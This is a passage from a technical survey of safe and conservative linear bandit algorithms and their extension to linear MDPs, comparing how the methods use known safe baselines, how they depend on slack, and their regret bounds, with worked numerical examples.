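A single factor, fixed in advance, therefore works in every round. The learner doesn't know $r^\star$, but it can use $1 - r_0$ in place of $r^\star - r_0$ because rewards in this model are at most 1. The 2020 version used the cruder value $1 + 2/(\tau-c_0)$. The 2024 paper by Pacchiano and colleagues made the factor depend on the baseline's reward, which lowers it from 7.7 to 3.7 when the slack is 0.3 and $r_0 = 0.6$. Safe-LTS widens its random draws by a factor of the same form, with $\tau$ as the slack and the bound $LS$ in place of the reward gap.

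A larger bonus makes the learner persist longer with actions that turn out to be poor, so regret grows in proportion to $\kappa$. Logarithms aside, it is at most of order

$$\Big(1 + \frac{1-r_0}{\tau-c_0}\Big)\,d\sqrt{T}.$$

If $r_0 = 0.6$ and the slack falls from 0.3 to 0.03, the expression in brackets rises from 2.3 to 14.3. With several cost limits, the expression uses the smallest slack.

Some dependence on the slack is unavoidable. Pacchiano and colleagues prove that, in long enough runs, every algorithm has on some problem a regret of at least the larger of two terms. The first is about $d\sqrt{T}/59$, and the second is

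$$\frac{1}{21}\cdot\frac{1-r_0}{(\tau-c_0)^2}.$$

The second term comes from comparing two problems that differ only in the cost of one action. In the first problem, this action costs slightly more than the limit. In the second, it costs slightly less and is the best choice. The two costs differ by three times the slack, so telling them apart takes a number of trials proportional to $1/(\tau-c_0)^2$, and in the first problem those trials lose reward.

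With $r_0 = 0.5$, cutting the slack from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the second term from about 2 to about 240. If the slack is as small as $1/\sqrt{T}$ (0.001 for a million rounds), the lower bound grows in proportion to $T$, so no algorithm can guarantee that its average loss per round goes to zero. The upper and lower bounds don't match, and Pacchiano and colleagues leave open whether the lower bound's dependence on the squared slack is the best possible.

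### A lottery over actions, or a blended action

A mixture can be a lottery or a blend. In a lottery, the learner plays the untested action in 37.5% of rounds and the baseline in the rest. In a blend, it plays one intermediate action in every round, such as a dose 37.5% of the way from the standard dose to the new one. Both have the same average cost, but only the blend stays within the limit in every round. If the untested action actually costs 1, the lottery exceeds the limit by 0.5 whenever the learner plays that action.

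OPLB draws each action at random from a distribution it chooses, so it guarantees safety only on average over that draw. That may be enough for a company that cares about its overall opt-out rate, but it doesn't protect a patient who happens to be given the dangerous drug.

For the stricter requirement, the 2024 paper has a separate algorithm, LC-LUCB, which chooses single actions and keeps each of them below the limit with high probability. It uses the same enlarged bonus and has a regret bound of the same order, but it needs an action set that is star-convex around $a_0$, meaning that every blend of the baseline with another action is available.

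An ordinary multi-armed bandit fails this condition because its actions are separate and can't be blended. Playing the safe action also gives no information about the others. Pacchiano and colleagues therefore describe the strict version as impossible to solve for such bandits. The lottery version remains solvable and is simple, because with one cost limit the best lottery never needs more than two actions. If one action has a pessimistic cost below the limit and the other above it, the probability of playing the higher-cost action equals the safe share $\alpha$ from the mixing formula.

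The same distinction arises when cost is a nonlinear function of the action. The average cost of a lottery is still the weighted average of its actions' costs, but the cost of a blend may differ, since half a dose may cause much more than half the harm. The 2024 paper extends the lottery version, but not the strict version, to nonlinear costs, and notes that some safe actions may then be impossible to explore safely.

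The strict version can be easier to compute. If the action set consists of finitely many line segments that start at $a_0$, LC-LUCB only has to find the furthest point on each segment that passes the cost test. The optimistic reward is convex along each segment, so it is highest either at that point or at $a_0$. OPLB can remain intractable even on such a set.

Simulations in the 2024 paper agree with the theory about slack. With a zero-cost baseline and limits of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, LC-LUCB had its highest regret at the smallest limit. It had lower regret than Safe-LTS at all three limits while satisfying the constraint. For the lottery version with 5, 10 and 20 separate actions, regret again rose as the limit fell. The tests were small, with only ten runs per setting.

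### When the baseline's cost is unknown

A hospital may be confident that its standard treatment is safe without knowing exactly how far below the limit its side effects are. In that case, the learner can safely measure $c_0$ during the run by repeating that treatment.

In the procedure from the 2024 paper, the learner plays $a_0$ repeatedly and averages the cost readings. It stops measuring cost once the average plus three error bars is at most $\tau$. With high probability, the estimated slack is then between half and one and a half times the true slack, which is accurate enough to set the reward bonus. The learner estimates $1 - r_0$ in the same way. It then starts the main algorithm with these data, but now has to estimate costs in every direction, including the direction of $a_0$.

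With noise of scale 1, the number of rounds needed to measure the slack is between

$$\frac{8\log(2T/\delta)}{(\tau-c_0)^2} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{32\log(2T/\delta)}{(\tau-c_0)^2}.$$

For a run of a million rounds with $\delta = 0.01$, the measurement takes about 1,700 to 6,800 rounds if the slack is 0.3, and about 15,000 to 61,000 if it is 0.1. With a slack of 0.01, it would take at least 1.5 million rounds, longer than the whole run. If the slack is zero, the test never passes (unless an error bar misses the true value), so the learner keeps playing the baseline and stays safe but loses reward.

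The learner gives up at most $1-r_0$ per round while it measures the slack, so this part of the regret is of order $(1-r_0)/(\tau-c_0)^2$, up to a logarithmic factor. The lower bound depends on reward and slack in the same way even for a learner that knows $c_0$, so not knowing the exact cost is a fairly mild handicap. The learner must still know in advance that $a_0$ is safe, because otherwise repeating $a_0$ would not be an acceptable way to measure its cost.

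### Choosing first and scaling back afterwards

OPLB first restricts its options to safe policies, then looks for the best one among them. An algorithm can instead choose a promising action first, whether or not it is safe, and then move it towards the baseline until it passes the pessimistic cost test, as ROFUL does with the zero action as its baseline. With a baseline that costs 0.2 and a limit of 0.5, this step would keep $0.3/0.6 = 50\%$ of a tentative action that could cost 0.8, compared with 62.5% with the zero action.

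Scaling back removes the need for a fixed bonus factor. Hutchinson and colleagues point out that such a factor must be set in advance from worst-case quantities, such as the assumed bound on the length of the reward vector. The amount of scaling depends on the current confidence set, so it shrinks as data arrive.

Their regret bounds show when this helps. Suppose the limit is 0.5, the cost vector has length at most 1, and the designer assumes that the reward vector has length at most 2 when its true length is 1. The regret bound then has a factor of 8 for ROFUL and 10 for a fixed bonus. If the designer had assumed the true length of 1, the fixed bonus would have the smaller factor, 6.

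Analyzing directions also gives a sharper result when one direction is clearly best. Suppose the best safe action earns at least $\rho$ more than any safe action in a different direction. ROFUL then picks a wrong direction at most about $d^2/(\tau^2\rho^2)$ times, up to logarithmic factors. A learner that knows $\rho$ can play ROFUL until one direction is clearly best, then spend the remaining rounds learning how far it can go in that direction. This problem is one-dimensional, so the $\sqrt{T}$ term in the regret no longer depends on $d$.

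### S-COLTS

ROFUL's weakness is computation. Its tentative action has to be the best one over all the cost vectors that the data still allow, and this problem is intractable in general. S-COLTS, which Gangrade and Saligrama presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, keeps the scaling step but finds the tentative action by random sampling. (Its sister algorithms E-COLTS and R-COLTS need no known safe action, but they allow some violation.)

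The algorithm needs to know that $a_0$ is safe and has positive slack, but it doesn't need to know $c_0$. It first repeats $a_0$ until its lower estimate of the slack is at least half of its upper estimate, which takes a number of rounds of order $1/(\tau-c_0)^2$. Later it returns to $a_0$ whenever the baseline's own error bar exceeds a third of the estimated slack. In all other rounds it takes three steps:

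1. It adds random noise to its estimates of the reward vector and the cost vectors.
2. It finds the best action under these altered estimates, as if they were the truth. This is the tentative action.
3. It moves the tentative action towards $a_0$ until the result passes the pessimistic cost test, and plays it.

When there are several limits, Gangrade and Saligrama use the same noise for all of them in the first step. They draw a single random vector, scale it to match the current uncertainty, add it to the reward estimate and subtract it from every cost estimate. A draw that raises the best action's estimated reward therefore also lowers its estimated cost under every limit, so the chance of a useful draw does not fall as the number of limits grows. With independent noise for each cost vector, each limit would have a separate chance of ruling out the best action. If each of nine limits did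 so half the time, the best action would survive all nine in only about one round in 500.

With high probability S-COLTS never violates a limit, and its regret is, up to logarithms, at most of order

$$\Big(1 + \frac{r^\star - r_0}{\tau - c_0}\Big)\,d^{3/2}\sqrt{T} \;+\; \frac{r^\star - r_0}{(\tau-c_0)^2}\,d^2.$$

The second term comes from the rounds in which the learner repeats the baseline. The factor in the first term is like OPLB's, but it uses the actual reward gap between the baseline and the best safe action, whereas OPLB's uses the gap between the baseline and the highest conceivable reward. If the baseline earns 0.5, the best safe action earns 0.55 and the slack is 0.1, the factor is 1.5 for S-COLTS and 6 for OPLB. But the S-COLTS bound has an extra factor of $\sqrt{d}$, which Gangrade and Saligrama say appears in the bounds of all known efficient algorithms for linear bandits.

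The main benefit is speed. Earlier algorithms that rule out violations include the error bar $\beta_t\|a\|_{V_t^{-1}}$ in every constraint when they search for an action. This makes each constraint a curved one (a second-order cone constraint), which is slower to handle. Safe-LTS solves one problem with these constraints per round, and efficient versions of the optimistic algorithms solve $2d$. The search in S-COLTS has only linear constraints, apart from any curved boundaries of the action set itself. S-COLTS uses the error bar only in the third step, where the learner adjusts a single number.

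Gangrade and Saligrama compared S-COLTS with Safe-LTS on a problem with 9 dimensions and 9 unknown constraints, in 100 runs of 50,000 rounds. Neither algorithm violated a constraint in any run. On a laptop, all 100 runs took 18.7 minutes with S-COLTS and 96.7 minutes with Safe-LTS. S-COLTS also had slightly lower median regret.

This test gives limited evidence about named baselines for two reasons. The safe action was zero, with a slack of 0.27 under every limit, so the learner didn't have to estimate the slack. The noise was also about a tenth of the size the regret proof requires. The safety guarantee still holds with less noise because it depends only on the third step, but the regret bound doesn't cover this setting.

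OPLB and S-COLTS become harder to apply when circumstances change from round to round. Pacchiano and colleagues allow the set of actions to change, but they assume that the same safe action, with the same cost, is always available. Gangrade and Saligrama call this unrealistic, since a treatment that is safe for most patients may be dangerous for some. A more natural assumption is a known safe policy that picks a suitable treatment for each patient. The slack then differs between patients, and for an unfamiliar patient the learner may not know how far it can safely move from the baseline. Gangrade and Saligrama leave this problem open.

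### Which baseline is worth having

A designer sometimes has several safe actions to choose from. A company's current strategy is a natural candidate, because the company already knows roughly what it earns and what it costs. (Conservative bandits use such a strategy differently, as a minimum standard for reward.) The regret bound for S-COLTS gives a way to compare candidates. In this made-up example, the limit is 0.5 and the best safe treatment has a reward of 0.8:

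| Baseline | Reward | Cost | Reward gap | Slack | 1 + gap/slack | gap/slack² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Standard treatment | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 2.0 | 5 |
| Aggressive treatment | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 6.0 | 500 |

The aggressive treatment has the highest reward but is the worst starting point for learning, because it leaves almost no room to try anything else. Giving no treatment leaves the most room, but the learner loses a lot of reward whenever it has to fall back towards that option. The standard treatment has the lowest factor on the term that dominates the regret bound in long runs. These figures compare upper bounds, so they are a guide to the likely ranking but don't predict the regret itself.

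A baseline with a higher reward may not be an improvement. Suppose the best treatment costs 0.5, and the designer replaces the standard treatment with an equal blend of the two. The blend has a reward of 0.7 and a cost of 0.4, so both the reward gap and the slack fall from 0.2 to 0.1. The main factor stays at 2.0, but the last column doubles from 5 to 10. A new baseline lowers the main factor only if the share of the reward gap it closes is larger than the share of the slack it uses up. For example, a treatment with a reward of 0.7 and a cost of 0.3 would lower the factor to 1.5, because it halves the gap and leaves the slack at 0.2.

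## The current strategy as the baseline: conservative bandits

Most organisations that consider using a learning algorithm already make the same decisions in some other way, and this current strategy is the most common source of a baseline in practice.

Conservative bandits are bandit problems that use the current strategy as the baseline. They usually have no separate cost. The learner must earn at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of what the current strategy would have earned, so $\alpha = 0.1$ means that the organisation will risk up to 10% of its present performance. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) describes a manager who lets an algorithm run alongside the company's strategy and shuts it down if it loses too much. Even an algorithm that might do better in the long run therefore has to limit its early losses.

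### A minimum for the total, or for every round

Let $r_0$ be the expected reward of the baseline action $a_0$. (It may differ from one customer to the next, but a constant $r_0$ keeps the formulas short.) The cumulative rule sets a minimum for the learner's total expected reward so far:

$$\sum_{s=1}^{t} \langle a_s, \theta\rangle \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\,t\,r_0 \quad \text{for every round } t.$$

Wu and co-authors introduced this rule in 2016 for bandits with separate actions, and Kazerouni and colleagues extended it to linear bandits. *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Khezeli and Bitar, 2020) uses a stricter rule that requires $\langle a_t, \theta\rangle \ge (1-\alpha)\,r_0$ in each round.

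Suppose the baseline earns 10 per round and $\alpha = 0.1$. After 100 baseline rounds, the learner has earned 1,000. If it then plays 11 rounds that earn nothing, its total is still 1,000, just above the $0.9 \times 10 \times 111 = 999$ that the cumulative rule requires. A twelfth such round would break the rule. The per-round rule forbids even one, because every action must earn at least 9.

As with cost limits, a cumulative rule suits revenue better than it suits patient treatment. A learner that satisfies the per-round rule also satisfies the cumulative rule, but the converse is false.

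The per-round rule is a special case of the safe linear bandit. If cost is reward with its sign reversed, the baseline's cost is $c_0 = -r_0$, the limit is $\tau = -(1-\alpha)r_0$, and the slack $\tau - c_0$ is $\alpha r_0$, or 1 in the example. This special case is easier than the general one. With a separate cost, the best safe action often lies exactly on the limit. Here the action with the highest reward is also the safest, and its margin is

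$$\Delta = (r^\star - r_0) + \alpha r_0,$$

where $r^\star$ is its reward. The margin is never smaller than the slack, and the learner knows this in advance.

### CLUCB: saving up for exploration

Kazerouni and colleagues' algorithm, CLUCB (conservative linear upper confidence bound), follows the cumulative rule. In each round it takes these steps:

1. It finds the action with the highest optimistic reward.
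2. It computes the lowest total reward, given its confidence set, that this action and all its earlier optimistic choices could have. To this it adds the baseline's known reward for every round in which it played the baseline.
3. If the sum is at least $(1-\alpha)\,t\,r_0$, it plays the optimistic action and updates its confidence set. Otherwise it plays the baseline.

With the numbers above, suppose an untried action might earn nothing. CLUCB plays the baseline for nine rounds and earns 90. The rule requires a total of 90 by the end of round ten, so CLUCB can try the action for the first time in that round. Each baseline round adds 1 to the exploration budget but gives no new information about $\theta$, because the baseline's reward is already known.

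One might expect the learner to keep returning to the baseline forever. It doesn't, because the budget grows faster than the cost of learning. After $m$ optimistic rounds, estimation errors could have cost the learner at most about $C\sqrt{m}$, where $C$ depends on the dimension and the noise and, up to logarithms, not on the length of the run. If $n$ is the number of baseline rounds so far, CLUCB plays the baseline again only if

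$$\alpha r_0\, n \;<\; C\sqrt{m} - \big(\alpha r_0 + r^\star - r_0\big)\,m .$$

The right-hand side first rises with $m$ and then falls below zero. Its highest value gives

$$n \;<\; \frac{C^2}{4\,\alpha r_0\,(\alpha r_0 + r^\star - r_0)} ,$$

which does not depend on $T$. Total regret is therefore the usual $d\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithms, plus a constant for the baseline rounds. The constant is large when $\alpha$ is small. If the baseline is nearly optimal, halving $\alpha$ roughly quadruples the bound on baseline rounds, although each of those rounds then loses very little.

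In simulations with 100 actions, CLUCB never broke the rule, while an ordinary optimistic algorithm broke it in many of the first 1,000 rounds. But CLUCB is often more cautious than the rule requires. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) tested a version for separate actions that could check the rule against the true rewards. Its regret was almost as low as with no rule, so most of the extra regret comes from loose estimates of how much the learner has already earned.

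The improved algorithm changes CLUCB in two ways. First, it estimates past reward by adding up the rewards it actually received, which gives an error of only about $\sqrt{m}$. CLUCB uses the confidence set for $\theta$ instead, and its error grows like $\sqrt{dm}$. Second, the improved algorithm picks the most optimistic action among all those that pass the check. CLUCB considers only the most optimistic action overall and the baseline, so it can miss a third action that is promising and passes the check.

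Garcelon and colleagues tested the new algorithm on the Jester collection of joke ratings. The learner had to find out which of 40 jokes a new user liked, the baseline was the tenth-best joke, and $\alpha$ was 0.01. Over 100,000 rounds, the new algorithm had less than half of CLUCB's regret. The preferences came from real users, but the noise was simulated and the test did not model users leaving after a bad joke, so it shows more about efficiency than about safety in use.

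They also point out that a manager is more likely to check results every few days than after every round. If the checks come every 100 rounds, the learner can earn nothing in the first 10 rounds and play the baseline in the other 90, which gives it 900, exactly the required amount. It can explore before it has saved anything because it can make up the loss before the check. The regret bound is the same as without the rule if the checks are far enough apart, but the learner must meet the rule in every round if a check can come at any time.

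### Making baseline rounds informative

Under the per-round rule, the learner cannot carry slack from one round to the next, and repeating the baseline would teach it nothing new. Khezeli and Bitar therefore mix the baseline with a small random action, as in the earlier mixing argument. The slack, which they call an exploration budget, limits the size of the random share. The random part points in a different direction each time, so the learner gradually learns about all of $\theta$.

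Their algorithm, SEGE (Safe Exploration and Greedy Exploitation), otherwise plays the action that looks best under its current estimate, provided that even a pessimistic estimate of its reward meets the rule. This greedy choice includes no bonus for uncertainty, so SEGE needs forced exploration to keep the smallest eigenvalue of $V_t$, which measures how well it has explored the least-known direction, at least proportional to $\sqrt{t}$. This can take about $\sqrt{T}$ exploration rounds, and total regret is also about $\sqrt{T}$.

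Khezeli and Bitar compared SEGE with CLUCB in a two-dimensional simulation where each action had to earn 80% of the baseline's reward. SEGE met this requirement in every round of all 250 runs. CLUCB broke it early on, as expected, because it was designed for the cumulative rule. SEGE's regret rose faster at first and then slowed.

In their 2020 paper, Moradipari and colleagues cut the number of exploration rounds from about $\sqrt{T}$ to about $\log T$. Their algorithm is called SCLTS (stage-wise conservative linear Thompson sampling), and each round goes as follows:

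1. It draws a random reward vector near its current estimate.
2. It computes the estimated safe set, here the actions whose pessimistic reward is at least $(1-\alpha)r_0$.
3. If the set isn't empty and the learner has explored every direction well enough, it plays the best action in the set for the vector it drew.
4. Otherwise it plays the baseline mixed with a random vector of length 1. The random share is $\rho = \alpha r_0/(S + r_0)$, which is small enough to be safe whatever the vector.

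"Well enough" has a precise meaning. As with Safe-LUCB, the best action is certain to pass the safety test once its error bar is at most $\Delta/2$. The error bar is at most $L\beta_t$ divided by the square root of the smallest eigenvalue of $V_t$, so it is sufficient that

$$\lambda_{\min}(V_t) \;\ge\; \Big(\frac{2L\beta_t}{\Delta}\Big)^2 .$$

Safe-LUCB couldn't detect when it had reached this point, because $\Delta$ was unknown. SCLTS can use $\alpha r_0$ in place of $\Delta$, or a larger value if the baseline is known to be worse than the best action by some margin.

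The right-hand side grows only like $\log t$, because $\beta_t$ grows like $\sqrt{\log t}$. On average, each mixed round raises the smallest eigenvalue by an amount proportional to $\rho^2$. About $\log T$ mixed rounds are therefore enough, and after that the random draws provide any further exploration the learner needs.

However, the constant in front of the logarithm can be very large. If the learner knows only that $\Delta \ge \alpha r_0$, the number of mixed rounds is proportional to $1/\alpha^4$, because a smaller $\alpha$ reduces both the random share and the known margin. In a two-dimensional problem with $r_0 = 0.5$, $S = L = \lambda = 1$, noise of scale 0.1, $\delta = 0.01$ and a million rounds, SCLTS needs about 15,000 mixed rounds when $\alpha = 0.5$. When $\alpha = 0.1$, it would need more than nine million, so it would still be mixing when the run ended. In Moradipari and colleagues'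 own simulations, which used $\alpha = 0.2$, SCLTS had lower regret than SEGE, and its regret varied less between problems. Neither per-round algorithm was tested on real data in these papers.

*Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Afsharrad, Moradipari and Lall, 2025) extends the per-round rule to a network of $N$ agents. All agents play the same action, and each sees its own reward and exchanges results with its neighbours. The regret bound is about $d\sqrt{T/N}$, times a factor for the rounds spent communicating. This factor is small in well-connected networks. In a simulation, the estimation error fell from 0.0033 with one agent to 0.00055 with 100, but only to 0.00052 with 1,000, so adding agents beyond 100 helped much less than the theory's $1/\sqrt{N}$ rate would suggest.

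In this version, the rule applies to the average reward across the network. If the baseline earns 10 at each of two hospitals, an action that earns 18 at one and nothing at the other averages 9 and counts as safe.

### What running logs reveal

These algorithms assume that the organisation knows $r_0$, which it can usually estimate well from old records. If individual rewards vary by about 5 around their average, 10,000 recorded rounds are enough to estimate that average to within about 0.1.

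Kazerouni and colleagues warn that knowing the baseline's reward does not determine $\theta$. Suppose the baseline is the action $(1,1)$, an email combined with a discount, and it earns 10. The records fit $\theta = (5,5)$, $(10,0)$ and $(0,10)$ equally well. Sending the email without the discount could therefore earn 5, 10 or nothing, and more records of the same combination wouldn't determine which. Records are more informative if the strategy treated different customers differently, because they then cover more directions.

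Sometimes the organisation doesn't know $r_0$ well enough, for example because the strategy is new. The learner then has to estimate it along with everything else. Kazerouni and colleagues rewrite the cumulative rule so that baseline rounds appear on one side only:

$$\text{reward from other actions} + \alpha\,n\,r_0 \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\,m\,r_0 ,$$

where $n$ counts baseline rounds and $m$ counts the others, including the one under consideration. The learner uses the lowest plausible values on the left and the highest plausible value of $r_0$ on the right. If $r_0$ lies between 9 and 11, then 100 baseline rounds pay for 9 rounds that earn nothing, compared with 11 when the learner knows that $r_0$ is 10. Baseline rounds are now informative too, because they narrow this range, so the learner includes them in its confidence set.

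For the per-round rule, Moradipari and colleagues require an action's lowest plausible reward to be at least $1-\alpha$ times the baseline's highest plausible reward. This raises their bound on the number of mixed rounds by a factor of about $(2-\alpha)^2$, or 3.6 for $\alpha = 0.1$. In both cases regret still grows like $\sqrt{T}$. The learner must still know a positive lower bound on $r_0$, but Khezeli and Bitar's method already needs only a lower bound on the baseline's reward.

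### Does the rule allow a loss of αT?

Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis object to this notion of safety in *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) and *Prudent-Banker* (2026). They argue that guaranteeing $1-\alpha$ times the baseline's reward allows regret of order $\alpha T$ against the best policy.

On its own, the rule allows a learner to repeat the baseline forever, or even to do worse. If the baseline earns 10 per round, the best action earns 12, and the rule permits earning 9, then a learner that repeats the baseline falls short of the best action by 2 in every round, and one that always earns 9 falls short by 3.

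But CLUCB and SCLTS also guarantee that regret grows only like $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithms, so they can't keep losing a fixed share. The proofs assume that $\theta$ never changes. If rewards can shift arbitrarily from round to round, the regret guarantee fails and the objection applies again, since only the rule itself could still offer protection.

Hu and colleagues ask for a stronger guarantee, that the total loss relative to the baseline hardly grows over time. This matters most when the current strategy is already the best one available. Over a million rounds with $r_0 = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the rule allows a shortfall of 100,000. Ignoring constants, a $\sqrt{T}$ bound reduces this to about 1,000, and a $\log^2 T$ bound reduces it to about 190. Hu and colleagues' first algorithm, COMPASS-Hedge, has a bound of order $\log^2 T$ that holds even if rewards change arbitrarily.

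COMPASS-Hedge mixes the baseline with Hedge, a standard algorithm that gives more weight to actions with better past results. It starts with an assumed bound $R$ on Hedge's regret and gives Hedge a weight of only $1/R$. While Hedge's regret is at most $R$, the mixture can lose at most 1 to the baseline. If some action beats the baseline by more than $2R$, Hedge must have beaten the baseline by at least $R$, so the mixture has gained at least 1. The algorithm then starts a new phase with double the weight on Hedge. This doubles both the possible loss and the gain needed to move on, so each is 8 in the fourth phase. By then the first three phases have gained at least $1 + 2 + 4 = 7$, which leaves a net loss of at most 1. The exact bound is slightly larger because each change of phase adds a small loss. If Hedge's regret exceeds $R$, the algorithm doubles $R$ and begins again with a small weight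 on Hedge.

The test on real data used daily prices of S&P 500 shares from 2015 to 2024, with an index fund as the baseline. COMPASS-Hedge stayed close to the fund while also keeping up with Nvidia, the best single share in hindsight. Ordinary Hedge fell well behind both. The test covers only one market over one decade, but it is a fair example of where the method fits. COMPASS-Hedge requires the result of every option after each round, and an investor can look up what every share earned. A hospital choosing between drugs lacks this information because it can't observe how a patient would have responded to the drugs the patient didn't take.

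Prudent-Banker works when the learner sees only the result of its own action, after a delay. Because missing results can make the losses from exploration look smaller than they are, the algorithm requires stronger evidence against the baseline when more results are outstanding. Its loss relative to the baseline stays nearly constant, and its regret is about $\sqrt{T/q} + \sqrt{D/q}$, where $D$ is the total delay and $q$ is the smallest probability that the baseline gives to any action. Hu and colleagues prove that no algorithm with such a small loss relative to the baseline can have much lower regret.

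The baseline must therefore play every action now and then because, as Tor Lattimore showed earlier, a learner that may lose only a constant amount compared with a single fixed action has to play that action almost always. It then can't detect when another action becomes better, so its worst-case regret grows in proportion to $T$. This result doesn't apply to conservative bandits because $\alpha$ gives them an exploration budget that grows with every round.

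The requirement is a serious restriction for safety. In Hu and colleagues' simulation, the baseline chose its main action about 90% of the time and spread the rest over 99 others. Prudent-Banker stayed close to this baseline or did better, with and without delays. But if one of those 99 actions were a dangerous drug, the baseline itself would violate a per-step limit whenever it chose that drug.

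### When the current strategy is not a safe baseline

A strategy can be profitable and still exceed a cost limit. Suppose a company's notification strategy earns 10 per user but has an annoyance cost of $c_0 = 0.6$, and the limit is $\tau = 0.5$, so the slack $\tau - c_0$ is −0.1. A conservative bandit would meet its reward target by staying near this strategy, but it would violate the cost limit.

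Moradipari and colleagues offer a variant, SCLTS-BF, that measures safety separately from reward. Every action must reach at least $1-\alpha$ times the baseline's safety score. This helps, but the standard is still relative to the baseline. If the current strategy keeps 95% of users and $\alpha = 0.1$, the variant allows actions that keep only 85.5%. A company that must keep at least 90% of its users would have to set $\alpha$ to about 0.05 or less. If the current strategy keeps only 88%, no value of $\alpha$ makes it a valid baseline.

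A baseline strategy can also stop being safe. The regret proofs for CLUCB, SCLTS and the multi-agent version assume that the baseline's reward stays above a fixed minimum for the whole run. Suppose bacteria become resistant to a hospital's usual antibiotic, and the drug's reward falls from 10 to 5. If the learner keeps estimating the baseline's reward, the per-round minimum falls from 9 to 4.5, and the learner can meet it while patients do much worse than before. If the learner keeps using the old figure of 10, it may find no action that meets the minimum of 9, and SCLTS then falls back on the same antibiotic.

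COMPASS-Hedge and Prudent-Banker allow for changing rewards, but their safety guarantees are also relative to the baseline, however badly it performs. When cost is separate from reward, the baseline's cost $c_0$ can also get worse. If it rises from 0.4 to 0.6 while the limit stays at 0.5, falling back on the baseline violates the limit, and the learner cannot tell this from records made before the change.

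## A safe action in every state: SLUCB-QVI

In an MDP, whether an action is safe can depend on the state, just as a hospital's usual treatment depends on the patient. The baseline therefore has to be a rule that gives a safe action for every state. Amani and colleagues (2021) assume that the learner has such a rule. Their algorithm, SLUCB-QVI (Safe Linear Upper Confidence Bound Q/V Iteration), extends OPLB's approach from bandits to linear MDPs.

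The limit $\tau$ applies to every step of every episode. In each state $s$, the learner knows an action $a_0(s)$ that is safe at every step $h$. It also knows that action's expected cost,

$$c_0 = \langle \phi(s, a_0(s)), \gamma_h\rangle < \tau,$$

which can differ between states and steps. Like Pacchiano and colleagues, Amani and colleagues call known safe actions necessary, and they suggest two places to find them. One is a company's current strategy. The other is a cost-neutral action, which may earn little but has a cost far below the limit.

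Because every state has a safe action, no action can lead to a dead end. The learner only needs to check an action's own cost, whereas the backward definition of safety used by Zuo and colleagues also requires a check of the states that might follow. The problem becomes an ordinary MDP in which some actions are off limits in each state and the learner has to find out which. (LSVI-NEW, a later algorithm, handles states with no safe action.)

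Knowing the baseline's cost in every state is a strong assumption because it can reveal the cost of every action, since all costs depend linearly on the same vector $\gamma_h$. Suppose there are two features. In one state the baseline has features $(0.8, 0.2)$ and costs 0.2, and in another it has features $(0.5, 0.5)$ and costs 0.35. The only solution to these two equations is $\gamma_h = (0.1, 0.6)$, so the learner could work out the cost of every action before it starts. In general, $d$ states with linearly independent baseline features are enough. The learner has costs left to learn only if the baseline features span fewer than $d$ dimensions, for example because the baseline actions all amount to doing nothing. SLUCB-QVI uses only the baseline cost of the state it is considering and doesn't combine costs across states to find $\gamma_h$.

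### How SLUCB-QVI chooses an action

SLUCB-QVI is a safe version of LSVI-UCB, which Jin and colleagues analysed for linear MDPs without constraints. Both algorithms estimate $Q_h(s,a)$, the total reward the learner can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$ and acts optimally afterwards. In a linear MDP, $Q_h(s,a) = \langle \phi(s,a), w_h\rangle$ for some unknown vector $w_h$, so the learner can estimate $Q_h$ by least squares.

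Before each episode, SLUCB-QVI works backwards from step $H$ to step 1. For each step, it computes the estimated safe sets and fits $w_h$ to data from past episodes. The target for each past visit is the reward received plus the highest score among the actions in the next state's estimated safe set. During the episode, the algorithm always picks the highest-scoring action in the current state's estimated safe set.

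Like OPLB, SLUCB-QVI splits each action's features into a multiple of the baseline's features and a remainder at right angles to them, so that only the second part of the cost is unknown:

$$\phi(s,a) = x\,\phi(s,a_0(s)) + \phi_\perp, \qquad \text{cost} = x\,c_0 + \langle \phi_\perp, \gamma_h\rangle.$$

Suppose the baseline has features $(1,0)$ and costs 0.2, and another action has features $(0.4, 0.6)$. The second action then costs 0.08 plus 0.6 times an unknown number. With a limit of 0.5, the learner can play it once it can infer from the data that this number is at most 0.7.

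In SLUCB-QVI, the baseline's direction depends on the state, whereas in OPLB it is fixed, so the learner splits its old data again for each state. It takes its cost readings for step $h$ from all states, subtracts from each the part that the current state's baseline explains, and fits the rest. Experience in one state therefore helps the learner judge actions in another.

The estimated safe set contains the actions that pass

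$$x\,c_0 + \langle \phi_\perp, \hat\gamma\rangle + \beta\,\|\phi_\perp\|_{V_\perp^{-1}} \le \tau,$$

where $\hat\gamma$ is the estimate for the second part and $V_\perp$ records how well the learner has explored the remaining directions. The baseline has no remainder, so it always passes and the set is never empty. With high probability, every other action that passes is safe too.

### A bonus that grows with the length of the episode

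The learner scores each action by

$$\min\Big\{\langle \phi(s,a), \hat w_h\rangle + \kappa\,\beta\,\|\phi(s,a)\|_{V_h^{-1}},\; H\Big\}.$$

As in OPLB, the factor $\kappa$ makes up for the possibility that the best safe action hasn't yet passed the safety test. Its size follows from the same argument about blends. The value $Q^\star$ of the best safe action takes the place of $r^\star$, and the proof counts the baseline's own future reward as zero, so the condition is now $\kappa \ge 1 + 2Q^\star/(\tau-c_0)$. With rewards of at most 1 per step, $Q^\star$ can be as large as $H$, so Amani and colleagues set

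$$\kappa = \frac{2H}{\tau-c_0} + 1.$$

For one-step episodes, this factor equals the one in the 2020 version of OPLB. With $H = 3$ and $\tau = 0.5$, it is 21 if the baseline's cost is 0.2 and 61 if the cost is 0.4.

Optimism matters more in an MDP than in a bandit because errors spread backwards through the episode. If the best action in some state at step 3 isn't in the estimated safe set yet, a learner without the larger bonus would undervalue that state, and so also the actions at step 2 that lead to it. It might then stop visiting the state and never collect the data needed to add the best action to the set. The proof rules this out by induction from the last step to the first.

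For $K$ episodes, and so $T = KH$ actions, the paper's regret bound is of order

$$\kappa\sqrt{d^3H^3T},$$

up to logarithms. This is $\kappa$ times the order of the LSVI-UCB bound. But $\kappa$ itself contains $H$, so longer episodes raise it too.

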